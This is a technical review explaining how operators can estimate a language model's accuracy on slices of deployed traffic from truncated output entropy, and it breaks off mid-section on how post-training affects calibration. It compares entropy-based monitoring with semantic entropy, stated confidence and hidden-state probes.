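# Estimating language-model accuracy on slices of deployed traffic from output entropy

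## Deployed traffic, slices and the log-probabilities a model returns

When a company runs a large language model as a service, users send requests to a server and the model writes responses. These requests and responses are the service's traffic. Output entropy can be used to estimate how often the responses are right without checking each one. The estimate relies on the probabilities that the model already computes for possible next words as it writes. The idea is that a model is wrong more often when its probabilities are spread over many candidates, and that a small statistical model can learn how much more often from a modest set of checked examples.

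### The operator's problem

Before launch, a developer tests a model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Deployed traffic comes without known answers, and one service may handle tax questions, code and condolence letters in proportions that change as customers come and go. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026), the fullest direct test of the entropy method, describes how operators currently curate benchmarks by hand and pay people to label responses from time to time. This works, but it is slow, expensive and too coarse to follow a single topic or group of customers.

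If a model is right 80 per cent of the time on some topic, an operator needs about 100 checked responses to estimate that figure to within eight percentage points. A weekly report on fifty topics would therefore require about 5,000 checks a week. Labels also go out of date as traffic changes. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, call fresh labels prohibitively expensive, especially where the incoming data keep changing.

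The usual substitute for a person is a judge model, a second language model that scores the responses of the first. It is faster, but each judgement costs money, so the cost of judging every response grows in proportion to the traffic. Its verdicts also differ from people's. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), a language model chose between answers that people had already compared, and agreed with them in 68 per cent of cases.

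An operator can of course judge only a sample. That is fine for the service as a whole and much less helpful for its parts, and the parts are where failures hide. A slice is a group of responses whose accuracy the operator wants separately, such as a topic or a customer segment, and slice accuracy is the share of correct responses within it. Here is an invented support assistant that answers 10,000 questions a month:

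| Slice | Responses | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 8,500 | 94% | 94% |
| Account settings | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Tax | 500 | 80% | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 92.9% | 90.9% |

Accuracy on tax questions has collapsed, but overall accuracy has changed by only two points. Someone who checks a few hundred responses a month would attribute a change that small to chance, and a one per cent sample would contain only about five tax questions. Overall accuracy can also fall when no slice has got worse. If tax questions double to 1,000 in May and billing questions fall to 8,000, it drops to 88.2 per cent.

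The operator wants a continuously updated accuracy figure for every slice, at almost no cost per response. This suggests using data the server already has.

### Tokens, log-probabilities and entropy

A language model writes in tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

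$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

These probabilities form the next-token distribution, which depends on the prompt and the text generated so far. The server samples from this distribution by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next position.

The temperature $\tau$ controls how random the draw is. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with raw scores of 2 and 0. The first token has a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.5, 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.73 at temperature 2. When the temperature is close to zero, the server effectively always picks the most likely token.

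A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives a token at one step. A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, a probability of 0.5 has a logprob of −0.69, and 0.01 has −4.61. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which can become too small to work with, so software adds the logprobs instead. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the logprob of the response is about −21, which corresponds to a probability below one in a billion. The response may still be correct, because its low probability mostly reflects its length and the number of other ways to write it. The logprob of a response therefore can't be converted directly into the chance that the answer is right.

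Logprobs can also be used to detect when a provider has changed the model behind a service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* does this by repeatedly requesting a single token and testing whether the average logprobs have changed. This method detects a change in the model but doesn't measure whether its answers are right. The paper also notes that logprobs are usually non-deterministic, so the same prompt sent twice to the same model can return slightly different values.

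Entropy condenses the next-token distribution into one number for how spread out it is. Ali, Irwin and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Lens*, give the standard definition, which goes back to Claude Shannon:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, the maximum for two tokens. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303$, or about 0.33 nats. With 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06 nats, and if one token has all the probability it is zero. A model that spread its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens would have an entropy of 11.5 nats.

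Entropy differs from the logprob of the token the server drew. In the 0.9 and 0.1 case, the drawn token has a logprob of −0.11 nine times out of ten and −2.30 otherwise. Entropy describes the model's state before the draw, so it is 0.33 whichever token comes up. It is the average of the two logprobs with their signs reversed, weighted by each token's probability.

### From log-probabilities to a slice estimate

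The method is a chain of five steps. For each response, the server returns the logprobs of the $k$ likeliest tokens at every step, with $k$ usually at most 20 where a service offers them at all. From these the operator computes an entropy per token, leaving out the rest of the vocabulary (hence "truncated entropy"), and the sequence of these values is the response's entropy trace. Responses differ in length and a classifier needs inputs of one size, so the operator next boils the trace down to an entropy profile, a fixed list of statistics such as the mean, the maximum, the spread and the sum. A trace of 0.02, 0.69, 0.05 and 0.33 has a mean of 0.27, a maximum of 0.69 and a sum of 1.09; the sum goes by the name of accumulated entropy. A small classifier, the probe, maps the profile to a probability that the response is correct, having learned to do so from responses that somebody has checked.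 Finally the operator averages these probabilities over a slice:

$$\text{slice estimate} = \frac{q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses in the slice and $q_1$ to $q_n$ are the probe's predictions for them. Three responses with predictions of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 give a slice estimate of 0.7. The estimate is right only if the probe's errors cancel out over the slice.

Different steps in this process need different metrics. Scores on single responses are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a random incorrect response as more suspect than a random correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. A score can therefore separate correct from incorrect responses very well and still be useless for estimating how many responses are correct.

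A probe is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 70 per cent of the responses to which it assigns 0.7 are correct. A probe that assigned 0.7 to every response in a set with 70 per cent accuracy would be calibrated on that set, even though its AUROC would be 0.5.

The simplest measure of error across slices is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and true accuracy. If the estimates for two slices are 0.80 and 0.60 and the true accuracies are 0.75 and 0.70, the MAE is 0.075. The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely estimates and true values follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. A constant offset doesn't affect it, so estimates that are all exactly 20 percentage points too high have a correlation of 1 and an MAE of 0.20. Such estimates are good enough for finding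 the worst slice but bad for deciding whether any slice meets a target.

Estimating accuracy is harder under distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is later applied to. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital that wants to use an X-ray classifier trained on other hospitals' images. The same problem arises when a probe trained on arithmetic problems is applied to questions about materials science. This is normal in monitoring, because the slices an operator most wants to know about are often new.

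### Where the method came from

This problem draws on two lines of research, the older of which produced scores for single outputs. In machine translation, developers wanted to tell users how far to trust a translation when no reference translation existed, and the best tools for this were trained on large sets of translations that people had graded. Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, looked instead for signals that a system already produces as it translates. Their scores included the mean logprob of the words, the mean entropy per step and the standard deviation of the logprobs. They added the standard deviation because an average can hide a word the system rated as very unlikely. For example, word probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same mean as 0.5 and 0.5. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*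 (2020) distinguished uncertainty about one token from uncertainty about the whole sequence. The second is much harder to estimate because it is impossible to average over the infinitely many possible sequences.

Scores like these rank outputs by how suspect they are, but they are not estimates of accuracy. A mean entropy of 0.4 nats might correspond to 90 per cent accuracy for one model and 50 per cent for another.

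Work on image classifiers instead aimed to estimate accuracy over a whole collection of unlabelled images. The obvious estimate is the classifier's average confidence, which is the probability it gives its top class, averaged over the collection. For a calibrated classifier, this equals the accuracy. Real classifiers are often overconfident, so Guillory and colleagues used only the change in average confidence. Suppose a classifier has 76 per cent accuracy and an average confidence of 0.82 on labelled images, and its average confidence falls to 0.70 on new ones. The method subtracts this 12-point fall from the accuracy and estimates 64 per cent. They also tried using the change in average entropy.

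Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which gives each prediction a confidence score that can be the top probability or the negative of the entropy. If a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 labelled images right, ATC sets a threshold that exactly 800 of the 1,000 scores exceed. The share of new images with scores above that threshold is the estimate of accuracy on the new images.

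Accuracy is easier to estimate for image classifiers in one respect, because they output a single distribution per image, over a fixed list of classes. A language model outputs one per token and may write hundreds of tokens before it reaches an answer. In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) gave each response one confidence score. For multiple-choice questions this was the share of probability on the chosen option, and for free-form answers it came from the summed logprobs of the tokens. They sorted the scores of a whole dataset, read off the percentiles and trained a small model to map this "confidence profile" to the dataset's accuracy. Each training example was a whole dataset under one prompt, so training examples are scarce, whereas a probe that learns from single responses has thousands.

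*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (2025) uses that second approach, predicting errors one example at a time and aggregating the predictions for each dataset. It focuses mainly on ranking datasets by model performance.

*Entropy-Lens* is the closest precedent for the classifier on entropies. Ali and colleagues converted a language model's intermediate state after each layer into a next-token distribution and took its entropy. They then used a simple classifier on these entropies to predict the model's family, the type of task and whether the answer to a multiple-choice question was right. They also use the term "entropy profile", but theirs runs across the layers for each token. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service do not have.

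*Entropy Sentinel* uses only the top 20 logprobs from the last layer at each step. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro combine the classifier on entropies with the older aim of estimating accuracy for a whole group. Their first version, from January 2026, covered only science and mathematics questions, which have reference answers for checking responses. A substantially revised version, out by August 2026, added responses to real users' prompts, including creative writing and open dialogue, which have no reference answers. A judge model scores each of these responses from 1 to 10, the authors rescale the score to between 0 and 1, and the probe predicts that score instead of the probability that the response is correct. For these slices, "accuracy" means the average judge score.

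## Entropy computed from a truncated distribution

The entropy formula sums over every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a service returns 20 logprobs per step, 99,980 terms of the sum are missing. The missing terms usually add almost nothing, but occasionally they make up nearly all of the entropy, and the computed value is then so low that the model looks very confident.

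### Three ways to treat the missing tokens

The simplest approach is to add up the available terms. If $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities of the $k$ likeliest tokens in descending order, the truncated entropy is

$$H_k = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \ln p_i$$

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro use this sum with $k = 20$. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka, Garnier and colleagues, 2025) uses it to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. The probabilities in the sum add up to less than 1, and the shortfall, $r = 1 - (p_1 + \dots + p_k)$, is the tail mass.

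An alternative is to renormalise by dividing each of the $k$ probabilities by $1 - r$ so that they add up to 1. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026) compute entropies this way in *HALT*, another hallucination detector. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) does the same, and also measures how far the distribution moves from one step to the next. Rescaling is a natural choice for that comparison, which needs proper distributions.

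Another method keeps the $k$ probabilities unchanged and adds one imaginary "other" token with probability $r$. *Certain but not Probable* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) does this with the top 20 logprobs from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) does it to find errors in text that GPT-4o has transcribed from images. That paper confusingly calls the result "truncated entropy", so readers comparing published values have to check the formula. The base of the logarithm also varies. Both papers and Moslonka and colleagues use base 2, which gives entropy in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats).

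Suppose a service returns only three probabilities, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, which leaves a tail mass of 0.10. The truncated entropy is 0.250 + 0.285 + 0.150, or 0.68 nats. Renormalising gives probabilities of 0.778, 0.167 and 0.056 and an entropy of 0.65 nats. Treating the tail as one "other" token adds $0.10 \times \ln 10$, or 0.23 nats, to the truncated entropy, for a total of 0.91 nats.

An operator who stores the truncated entropy and the tail mass can work out the other two later:

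$$H_{\text{renormalised}} = \frac{H_k}{1-r} + \ln(1-r), \qquad H_{\text{other}} = H_k + r \ln\frac{1}{r}$$

None of the three can exceed the true entropy. They differ in how far below it they fall.

### Bounds on what the tail adds

The returned values don't determine the true entropy, but they do limit it. The server returned the $k$ likeliest tokens, so no missing token can have a probability above $p_k$. Nor can any missing token have more than $r$, the total they all share. Each therefore contributes its probability times at least $\ln(1/\min(p_k, r))$, and since the missing probabilities add up to $r$, this gives a lower bound. The missing terms are largest when the tail is spread evenly, with $r/(V-k)$ for each of the $V-k$ missing tokens, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Writing $H$ for the true entropy:

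$$r \ln\frac{1}{\min(p_k,\, r)} \;\le\; H - H_k \;\le\; r \ln\frac{V-k}{r}$$

In the example, with a vocabulary of 100,000, the tail adds at least $0.10 \times \ln 20$, or 0.30 nats, which happens if two more tokens have a probability of 0.05 each. It adds at most $0.10 \times \ln 999{,}970$, or 1.38 nats, which happens if the other 99,997 tokens have a probability of about one in a million each. The true entropy is therefore between about 0.98 and 2.07 nats, and the truncated value of 0.68 could be anywhere from a third to 70 per cent of it.

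Moslonka and colleagues derive the same upper bound with a smaller vocabulary. They replace $V$ with 50 because the server in their experiments sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens. In the example above, this would lower the bound from 2.07 to 1.30 nats. But they report that their logprobs come from the model's raw scores, before any truncation. Every token in the vocabulary still has some probability at that stage, so the larger bound, which uses the full vocabulary, is the right one for the model's own entropy.

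### When maximal uncertainty looks like certainty

The worst case for truncation is a distribution spread evenly over the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens, each has a probability of 0.00001 and contributes 0.000115 nats to the entropy. The full entropy is 11.5 nats, as in the previous section, but the top 20 terms add up to 0.0023 nats. A model that gave 99.975 per cent of the probability to one token and the rest to a second would have the same truncated entropy.

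The problem starts well before this extreme. The table shows what happens with $k = 20$ when a model divides its probability evenly among more and more tokens (entropies in nats):

| Tokens sharing the probability | True entropy | Truncated | Renormalised | With "other" token | Tail mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
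| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.14 | 3.00 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 11.51 | 0.0023 | 3.00 | 0.0025 | 0.9998 |

Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over some number of tokens, and entropy is summed over only the 20 most likely, without renormalizing. The result rises as the number of tokens grows to 20 and then falls. A value of 0.92 nats could therefore come from a model choosing between two or three tokens or among a hundred.

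The truncation error also affects statistics computed over a whole response. The four-token trace in the previous section, 0.02, 0.69, 0.05 and 0.33, had a mean of 0.27. If a fifth token comes from the even distribution over 100,000 tokens, the true mean rises to 2.52, but the mean of the truncated values falls to 0.22. The maximum of the truncated values stays at 0.69 because the most uncertain step now has the lowest value in the trace.

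*Chainpoll* (2023), written when OpenAI's service returned five or six probabilities per step, objects to renormalising because it discards all information about the size of the tail. Five tokens that share 90 per cent of the probability evenly and five that share 10 per cent evenly both give an entropy of 1.61 nats. The objection is correct, and renormalising did give the lowest of the three values in the example with three tokens. But it does best in the extreme case, where it gives 3.00 nats. That is far too low but still indicates uncertainty, whereas the other two methods give almost zero.

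The remedy is to record the tail mass at every step, which takes one subtraction. A tail mass of 0.9998 shows that the truncated entropy is uninformative. If the operator also keeps $p_{20}$, the lower bound corrects much of the error. It exactly equals the true entropy in every row of the table, because each missing token with nonzero probability is as likely as the twentieth. Real tails fall away gradually, so the bound will be too low for them, but it will still be high when probability is spread evenly over many tokens.

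### How large the tail is in ordinary text

A language model's next-token distribution is rarely close to uniform over the vocabulary, because grammar and context rule out most words. After "The capital of France is", for example, very few tokens are plausible. A nearly uniform distribution would suggest a broken model or a very odd prompt.

Shapiro and colleagues measured the share of probability held by the most likely tokens in twelve language models. They fed existing responses through each model and recorded its probabilities at every step (teacher forcing), so the models were mostly not continuing their own text. Depending on the model, the most likely token held 57 to 65 per cent of the probability, the top five held 88 to 98 per cent, and the top 20 held 95 to 99.7 per cent. Shapiro and colleagues conclude that entropy from the top 20 closely approximates entropy from the full vocabulary.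 This is reasonable for the models near 99.7 per cent, since a tail of 0.3 per cent can add at most 0.05 nats. It doesn't follow for the models near 95 per cent, because a five per cent tail can add up to 0.73 nats, which is more than the whole truncated entropy in the worked example.

Moslonka and colleagues measured tail mass in 180,000 tokens of text generated by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. With only the ten most likely tokens kept at each step, the median tail mass was below 0.0001, and a tail that small adds at most about 0.002 nats of entropy. But most of the entropy in a response comes from a minority of uncertain steps, and the median doesn't show how large the tail is at those steps.

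*What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) gives more detail on that minority. Sneiderman ran models on rented or private hardware to get far more logprobs than commercial services return, then discarded some to imitate a service's limit. In 140 open-ended completions, truncating to $k = 20$ removed more than one per cent of the probability for about one token in five. A one per cent tail adds between 0.05 and 0.16 nats to the entropy. For multiple-choice questions, the calibration error was the same with five tokens as with 99,000. The source is a blog post and the sample is small, but the results are consistent with the Mistral figures in that the typical tail can be negligible even when a fifth of the tails are not.

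*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.999 between the top-20 approximation and the exact entropy. That supports using the approximation to tell uncertain tokens from certain ones, as the paper does. It is weaker evidence that the approximate values are close to the exact ones, because the correlation would be 1 even if truncation removed exactly a tenth of the entropy at every step.

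Some requests call for a wide spread of answers. Toney-Wails and Wails asked models to throw a dart at a map and name the country it hit. An even choice among the roughly 250 countries has an entropy of 7.96 bits, but entropy computed from 20 tokens and an "other" token can't exceed 4.4 bits at a single step. GPT-4.1's measured entropy was 3.47 bits. Most of that gap comes from the model's uneven choice rather than from truncation, because the model gave its chosen country an average probability of 0.23, compared with 0.004 for an even choice. But if the model had chosen evenly, the method couldn't have shown it. Requests for names, story openings or random picks probably have the same problem to a lesser degree.

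For slice estimates, differences in tail size between kinds of text matter more than the average tail size. Training a probe on truncated entropies largely corrects for an error that is the same on all text. But if the error is small for arithmetic and large for story openings, the model's output on story openings will look more certain than it is.

### Top 20 against the full vocabulary

Memoli Buffa and Del Corro checked whether truncation costs their method any predictive power. They took the responses of one model, Phi-3.5-mini, on three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and OlympiadBench (olympiad problems). They recomputed every entropy profile from the full vocabulary and compared how well each statistic separated correct from incorrect responses. The table gives the change in AUROC from the top 20 to the full vocabulary for some of the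 statistics, where a positive number means that the full vocabulary did better:

| Statistic | MATH | GSM8K | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.002 | 0.000 | +0.002 |
| Standard deviation | +0.005 | −0.001 | +0.003 |
| Maximum | +0.007 | 0.000 | −0.007 |
| Accumulated entropy | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Skewness | −0.016 | −0.002 | −0.021 |
| Kurtosis | −0.020 | −0.003 | −0.032 |

Most changes are below 0.01, which is much smaller than the variation from random sampling. When the same researchers had the model answer 500 MATH problems with three random seeds, the AUROC of mean entropy ranged from 0.66 to 0.73.

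Only skewness and kurtosis change by more, up to about 0.03. Skewness measures how lopsided the values in a trace are, and kurtosis measures how much of their spread comes from extremes. Both depend on high powers of each value's distance from the mean, so a few very uncertain steps can dominate them, and truncation removes the most from those steps. Using the full vocabulary made these two statistics slightly worse on all three benchmarks.

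Two studies of hallucination detectors varied $k$. Shapiro and colleagues trained their detector with different numbers of logprobs and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed hallucinations and false alarms. F1 rose from 0.593 with one logprob to 0.658 with ten and 0.670 with twenty. Moslonka and colleagues found that AUROC levelled off at about eight to ten logprobs. The gains shrink as $k$ grows, although neither study went beyond 20 in this test.

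There is decent evidence that 20 logprobs are enough to rank answers to a mathematics problem. But the full-vocabulary comparison covers only one model with under four billion parameters, and mathematical working is a favourable case because much of it consists of copied numbers and fixed notation. A larger model, or one writing fiction, could have heavier tails. AUROC here also compares responses only within one benchmark. If truncation halved every entropy on one benchmark and left another untouched, both AUROCs would stay the same, but a probe trained on the second would overestimate accuracy on the first. Ruling this out would require comparing slice estimates from truncated and full entropies, preferably on open-ended text. Operators who run the model on their own servers can do this because vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, has an option to return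 logprobs for the entire vocabulary.

### Logprobs before and after sampling adjustments

A server may change a model's probabilities before drawing a token. It may ban certain words, penalise repetition, apply the temperature or use top-p filtering, which keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. The server can record logprobs before these adjustments (raw) or after them (processed), so two servers running the same model on the same text can return different logprobs.

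According to its documentation, the current version of vLLM returns raw logprobs by default, and an operator can switch to processed ones. The previous version of its engine returned logprobs computed after penalties and temperature, so an upgrade could change every entropy in a log even if the model stayed the same. SGLang instead returns logprobs computed after the sampling adjustments unless the operator asks for the originals, according to its list of environment variables.

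In the earlier example of two tokens with raw scores of 2 and 0, the entropy is 0.37 nats at temperature 1 and 0.09 at temperature 0.5. Suppose an operator trains a probe on raw logprobs from vLLM, then moves the service to SGLang and keeps the temperature at 0.5. The measured entropy of uncertain steps like this one would fall to about a quarter of its former value, and the probe would tend to predict higher accuracy for every slice, although the answers are no better.

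Top-p filtering distorts the entropy differently because the server rescales the probabilities it keeps. If the top three tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.8, the server keeps the first two and rescales them to 0.82 and 0.18. The entropy drops to 0.47 nats, and the tail mass becomes exactly zero. Recording the tail mass therefore doesn't help detect truncation when the logprobs are taken after the filter.

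Processed values also depend on settings that may vary between requests. If one customer uses a temperature of 0.3 and another uses 1, the first customer's slice will look more certain even where the model's raw probabilities are identical. In vLLM, processed entropies shrink towards zero as the temperature falls, then jump back up at temperature zero because the code skips the temperature step there.

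Raw logprobs are the better choice for monitoring because they can't be recovered once a filter has deleted the tail. They can still be sharpened later by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling, which is nearly exact when the tail is small. Raw values have a drawback when the server restricts the output, for instance to a list of permitted tokens. vLLM computes them before it applies the list, so a step with only one permitted token can still have high entropy.

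A smaller problem is that vLLM adds the sampled token to the list if it was not among the top $k$, so a request for 20 logprobs sometimes returns 21. An entropy summed over the whole list then depends partly on which token was sampled. Summing over only the 20 most likely tokens avoids this.

Even with raw logprobs, temperature has some influence, because it affects which tokens the server draws and therefore the text the model continues. Moslonka and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.6 for one model, Falcon-3-10B, and their detector's AUROC changed by less than one percentage point. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro tried four temperatures between 0.3 and 1 on the 500 MATH problems. The AUROC of mean entropy rose from 0.66–0.70 at the lowest temperature to 0.72–0.75 at the highest, while that of accumulated entropy stayed between 0.79 and 0.84. Both tests again measure ranking, not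 the level of the predictions. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the probe whenever the serving configuration changes.

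## Uncertainty about the next word and the chance of being wrong

Token entropy is calculated without checking the text against the facts, so even an exact value helps estimate accuracy only if models spread their probability more widely when they are about to make mistakes.

### The argument from entropy to error

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, and it scores best when its probabilities match how often each token comes next. The training text leaves little doubt about a famous painter's birthplace, but for a minor painter the model may have learned only that the name of a town should follow. Its best prediction then divides the probability among many towns. Similarly, a model that can't reliably carry out a step in a calculation divides the probability among several digits.

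If the probability a model gives each candidate for the next word matches how often that candidate is right, entropy indicates the chance of error. Suppose a model chooses between two digits, one of which is correct. When their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats and the likelier digit is wrong one time in ten. When the probabilities are equal, the entropy is 0.69 nats and each digit is wrong half the time. Incorrect responses should therefore tend to have higher entropy than correct ones.

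Incorrect answers tend to have higher output entropy than correct ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro found that mean entropy separated the two on GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.74 to 0.86 for GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. They also tried the average negative logprob of the sampled tokens. For GPT-OSS this gave an AUROC of only 0.41 on MATH and 0.33 on GSM8K, so its correct answers tended to contain less probable tokens than its incorrect ones. This is puzzling because, at temperature 1, the negative logprob of the sampled token equals the entropy on average. The server sampled at temperature 0.5, which lowers the average but does not obviously explain the reversal.

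Even if entropy tracked the chance of error perfectly, it would not separate every right answer from every wrong one. A model that is evenly split between a right and a wrong digit has the same entropy at that step whichever digit it writes. Entropy at later steps may not reveal the error either, because the model continues from whatever it has written. If it writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then has to add 10, it will probably write 64 with very low entropy. An estimate of accuracy on a slice can still be right, because predicting 0.5 for each such response is correct on average, even though it doesn't identify which ones are wrong.

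### Harmless uncertainty and confident errors

Much of the entropy in a response comes from choices of wording that don't affect whether it is correct. If a model is equally likely to write "The answer is" and "The result is", the choice adds 0.69 nats. A wrong digit with a probability of 0.98 adds only about 0.10 nats if one other digit has the remaining 0.02. A correct solution with ten such choices of wording can accumulate 6.9 nats, while an incorrect one in fixed notation accumulates almost none. In written-out reasoning, entropy also tends to be high at words that link one step to the next and where the model checks its work.

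Averaging entropy across tokens can hide the uncertainty that matters. If a response has 200 tokens with an entropy of 0.20 nats each, replacing one of them with an even choice between two digits raises the mean to only 0.202 nats.

Creative requests are an extreme case of harmless uncertainty, since thousands of tokens could continue the first line of a story without being wrong. Conversely, entropy can be very low when a request calls for a random answer but the model strongly favors one. Toney-Wails and Wails asked GPT-4.1 ten times to flip a coin, and it answered "heads" every time. The entropy was 0.0002 bits, or 0.008 bits when the prompt specified a fair coin, whereas a real coin has an entropy of 1 bit. "Heads" is a valid answer, so the low entropy doesn't mislead a monitor that only checks validity. But a user would be badly wrong to take the model's near-certainty about its output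 for the odds of the coin.

Misconceptions that are often repeated in the training text are a more serious problem, because a model that predicts the text well will give them a high probability. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model stating that the capital of Australia is Sydney. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52 for token entropy in all four models it compares, which is hardly better than guessing.

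This test is harsher than monitoring in one respect. The models read answers that the dataset supplied instead of writing their own, and each question came with both correct and incorrect answers. A signal that depends only on question difficulty can't score above 0.5 in this design, though it would be useful in real traffic, where hard and easy questions are mixed.

A slice estimate can be accurate even when the model makes confident errors, because a probe trained on checked responses can learn how often they occur. Even a calibrated model is wrong on two per cent of the digits to which it gives a probability of 0.98. The estimate goes wrong when the error rate in a slice differs from the rate in the probe's training data. If a probe has learned that low-entropy answers are right 97 per cent of the time, it will overestimate their accuracy by 22 percentage points on a slice about folk medicine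 where only 75 per cent of them are right, and this mistake can't be detected from the entropy.

### Other signals and what they cost

Semantic entropy is designed to ignore differences in wording. The operator samples several responses to the same prompt, uses a second model to group them by meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. If seven of ten samples name Canberra and three name Sydney, the groups have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the semantic entropy is 0.61 nats. If all ten name Canberra, the semantic entropy is zero, even if the phrasing varies.

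This approach works well when a model's guesses vary. *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness* (Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues, 2026) cites an AUROC of about 0.8 for such methods on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. These methods can't expose a misconception that the model repeats in every sample, and their AUROC on TruthfulQA was only 0.55 to 0.60.

Another option is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) conclude in *LLM Microscope* that this barely beats always predicting the more common outcome, but their TriviaQA results are more mixed. When Llama 2 7B rated an answer it had given, the ratings predicted correctness with 63.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 62.1 per cent for the constant prediction. The gain was substantial for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 72.7 per cent compared with 56.7 per cent.

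A related method, P(True), asks the model whether an answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True". Cho and colleagues found that for Qwen2-7B, this method had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 on three ordinary question sets but only 0.48 on TruthfulQA. The misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests evidently affect the model's judgement of an answer as well as the answer itself. We can't tell from this comparison how well token entropy would do on the ordinary questions.

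Operators who run a model themselves can also use its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Cho and colleagues trained classifiers on them and reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA in the four models where token entropy was useless. The hidden states therefore contained information about truth that the output probabilities did not. However, classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA transferred poorly to three other question sets, where their AUROC averaged 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several datasets raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models. All of these results are for answers supplied to the model, and text that a model writes itself could be harder to classify.

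Ostmeier and colleagues used attention entropy instead. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token, and the entropy of those weights measures how widely the head spreads its attention. A classifier trained on these entropies had an average AUROC of 0.88 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.76 on two datasets it had not seen. Using the question alone, before the model answered, it scored 0.74. The classifier's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.21 higher than that of the best untrained scores, but those were single numbers such as mean token entropy, while the classifier learned from up to 50,000 labelled examples. A fairer comparison would include a classifier trained on an entropy profile.

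| Signal | What the operator needs | Added cost per response |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Top-k logprobs | Almost none |
| Semantic entropy | Several samples and a model to compare meanings | Several times the cost of the response |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or a second request |
| P(True) | Logprobs for a follow-up question | A second request |
| Hidden-state probe | Access to internal states | Small |
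| Attention probe | Access to attention weights | Less than one per cent |

Customers of a commercial service can use only the first four methods. Of these, only token entropy leaves the service's requests unchanged. Its main weakness is that it fails on misconceptions, as the more expensive methods also do.

### How post-training changes confidence

The argument from entropy to error depends on the model having learned to match the frequencies in text. Most deployed models have since gone through post-training, which turns a base model that continues text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation makes it favour answers that people or other models preferred, and reinforcement learning makes it favour those that earn a reward. Neither of the last two methods trains the model's probabilities to match frequencies, so there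 is less reason to expect the model to be calibrated afterwards.

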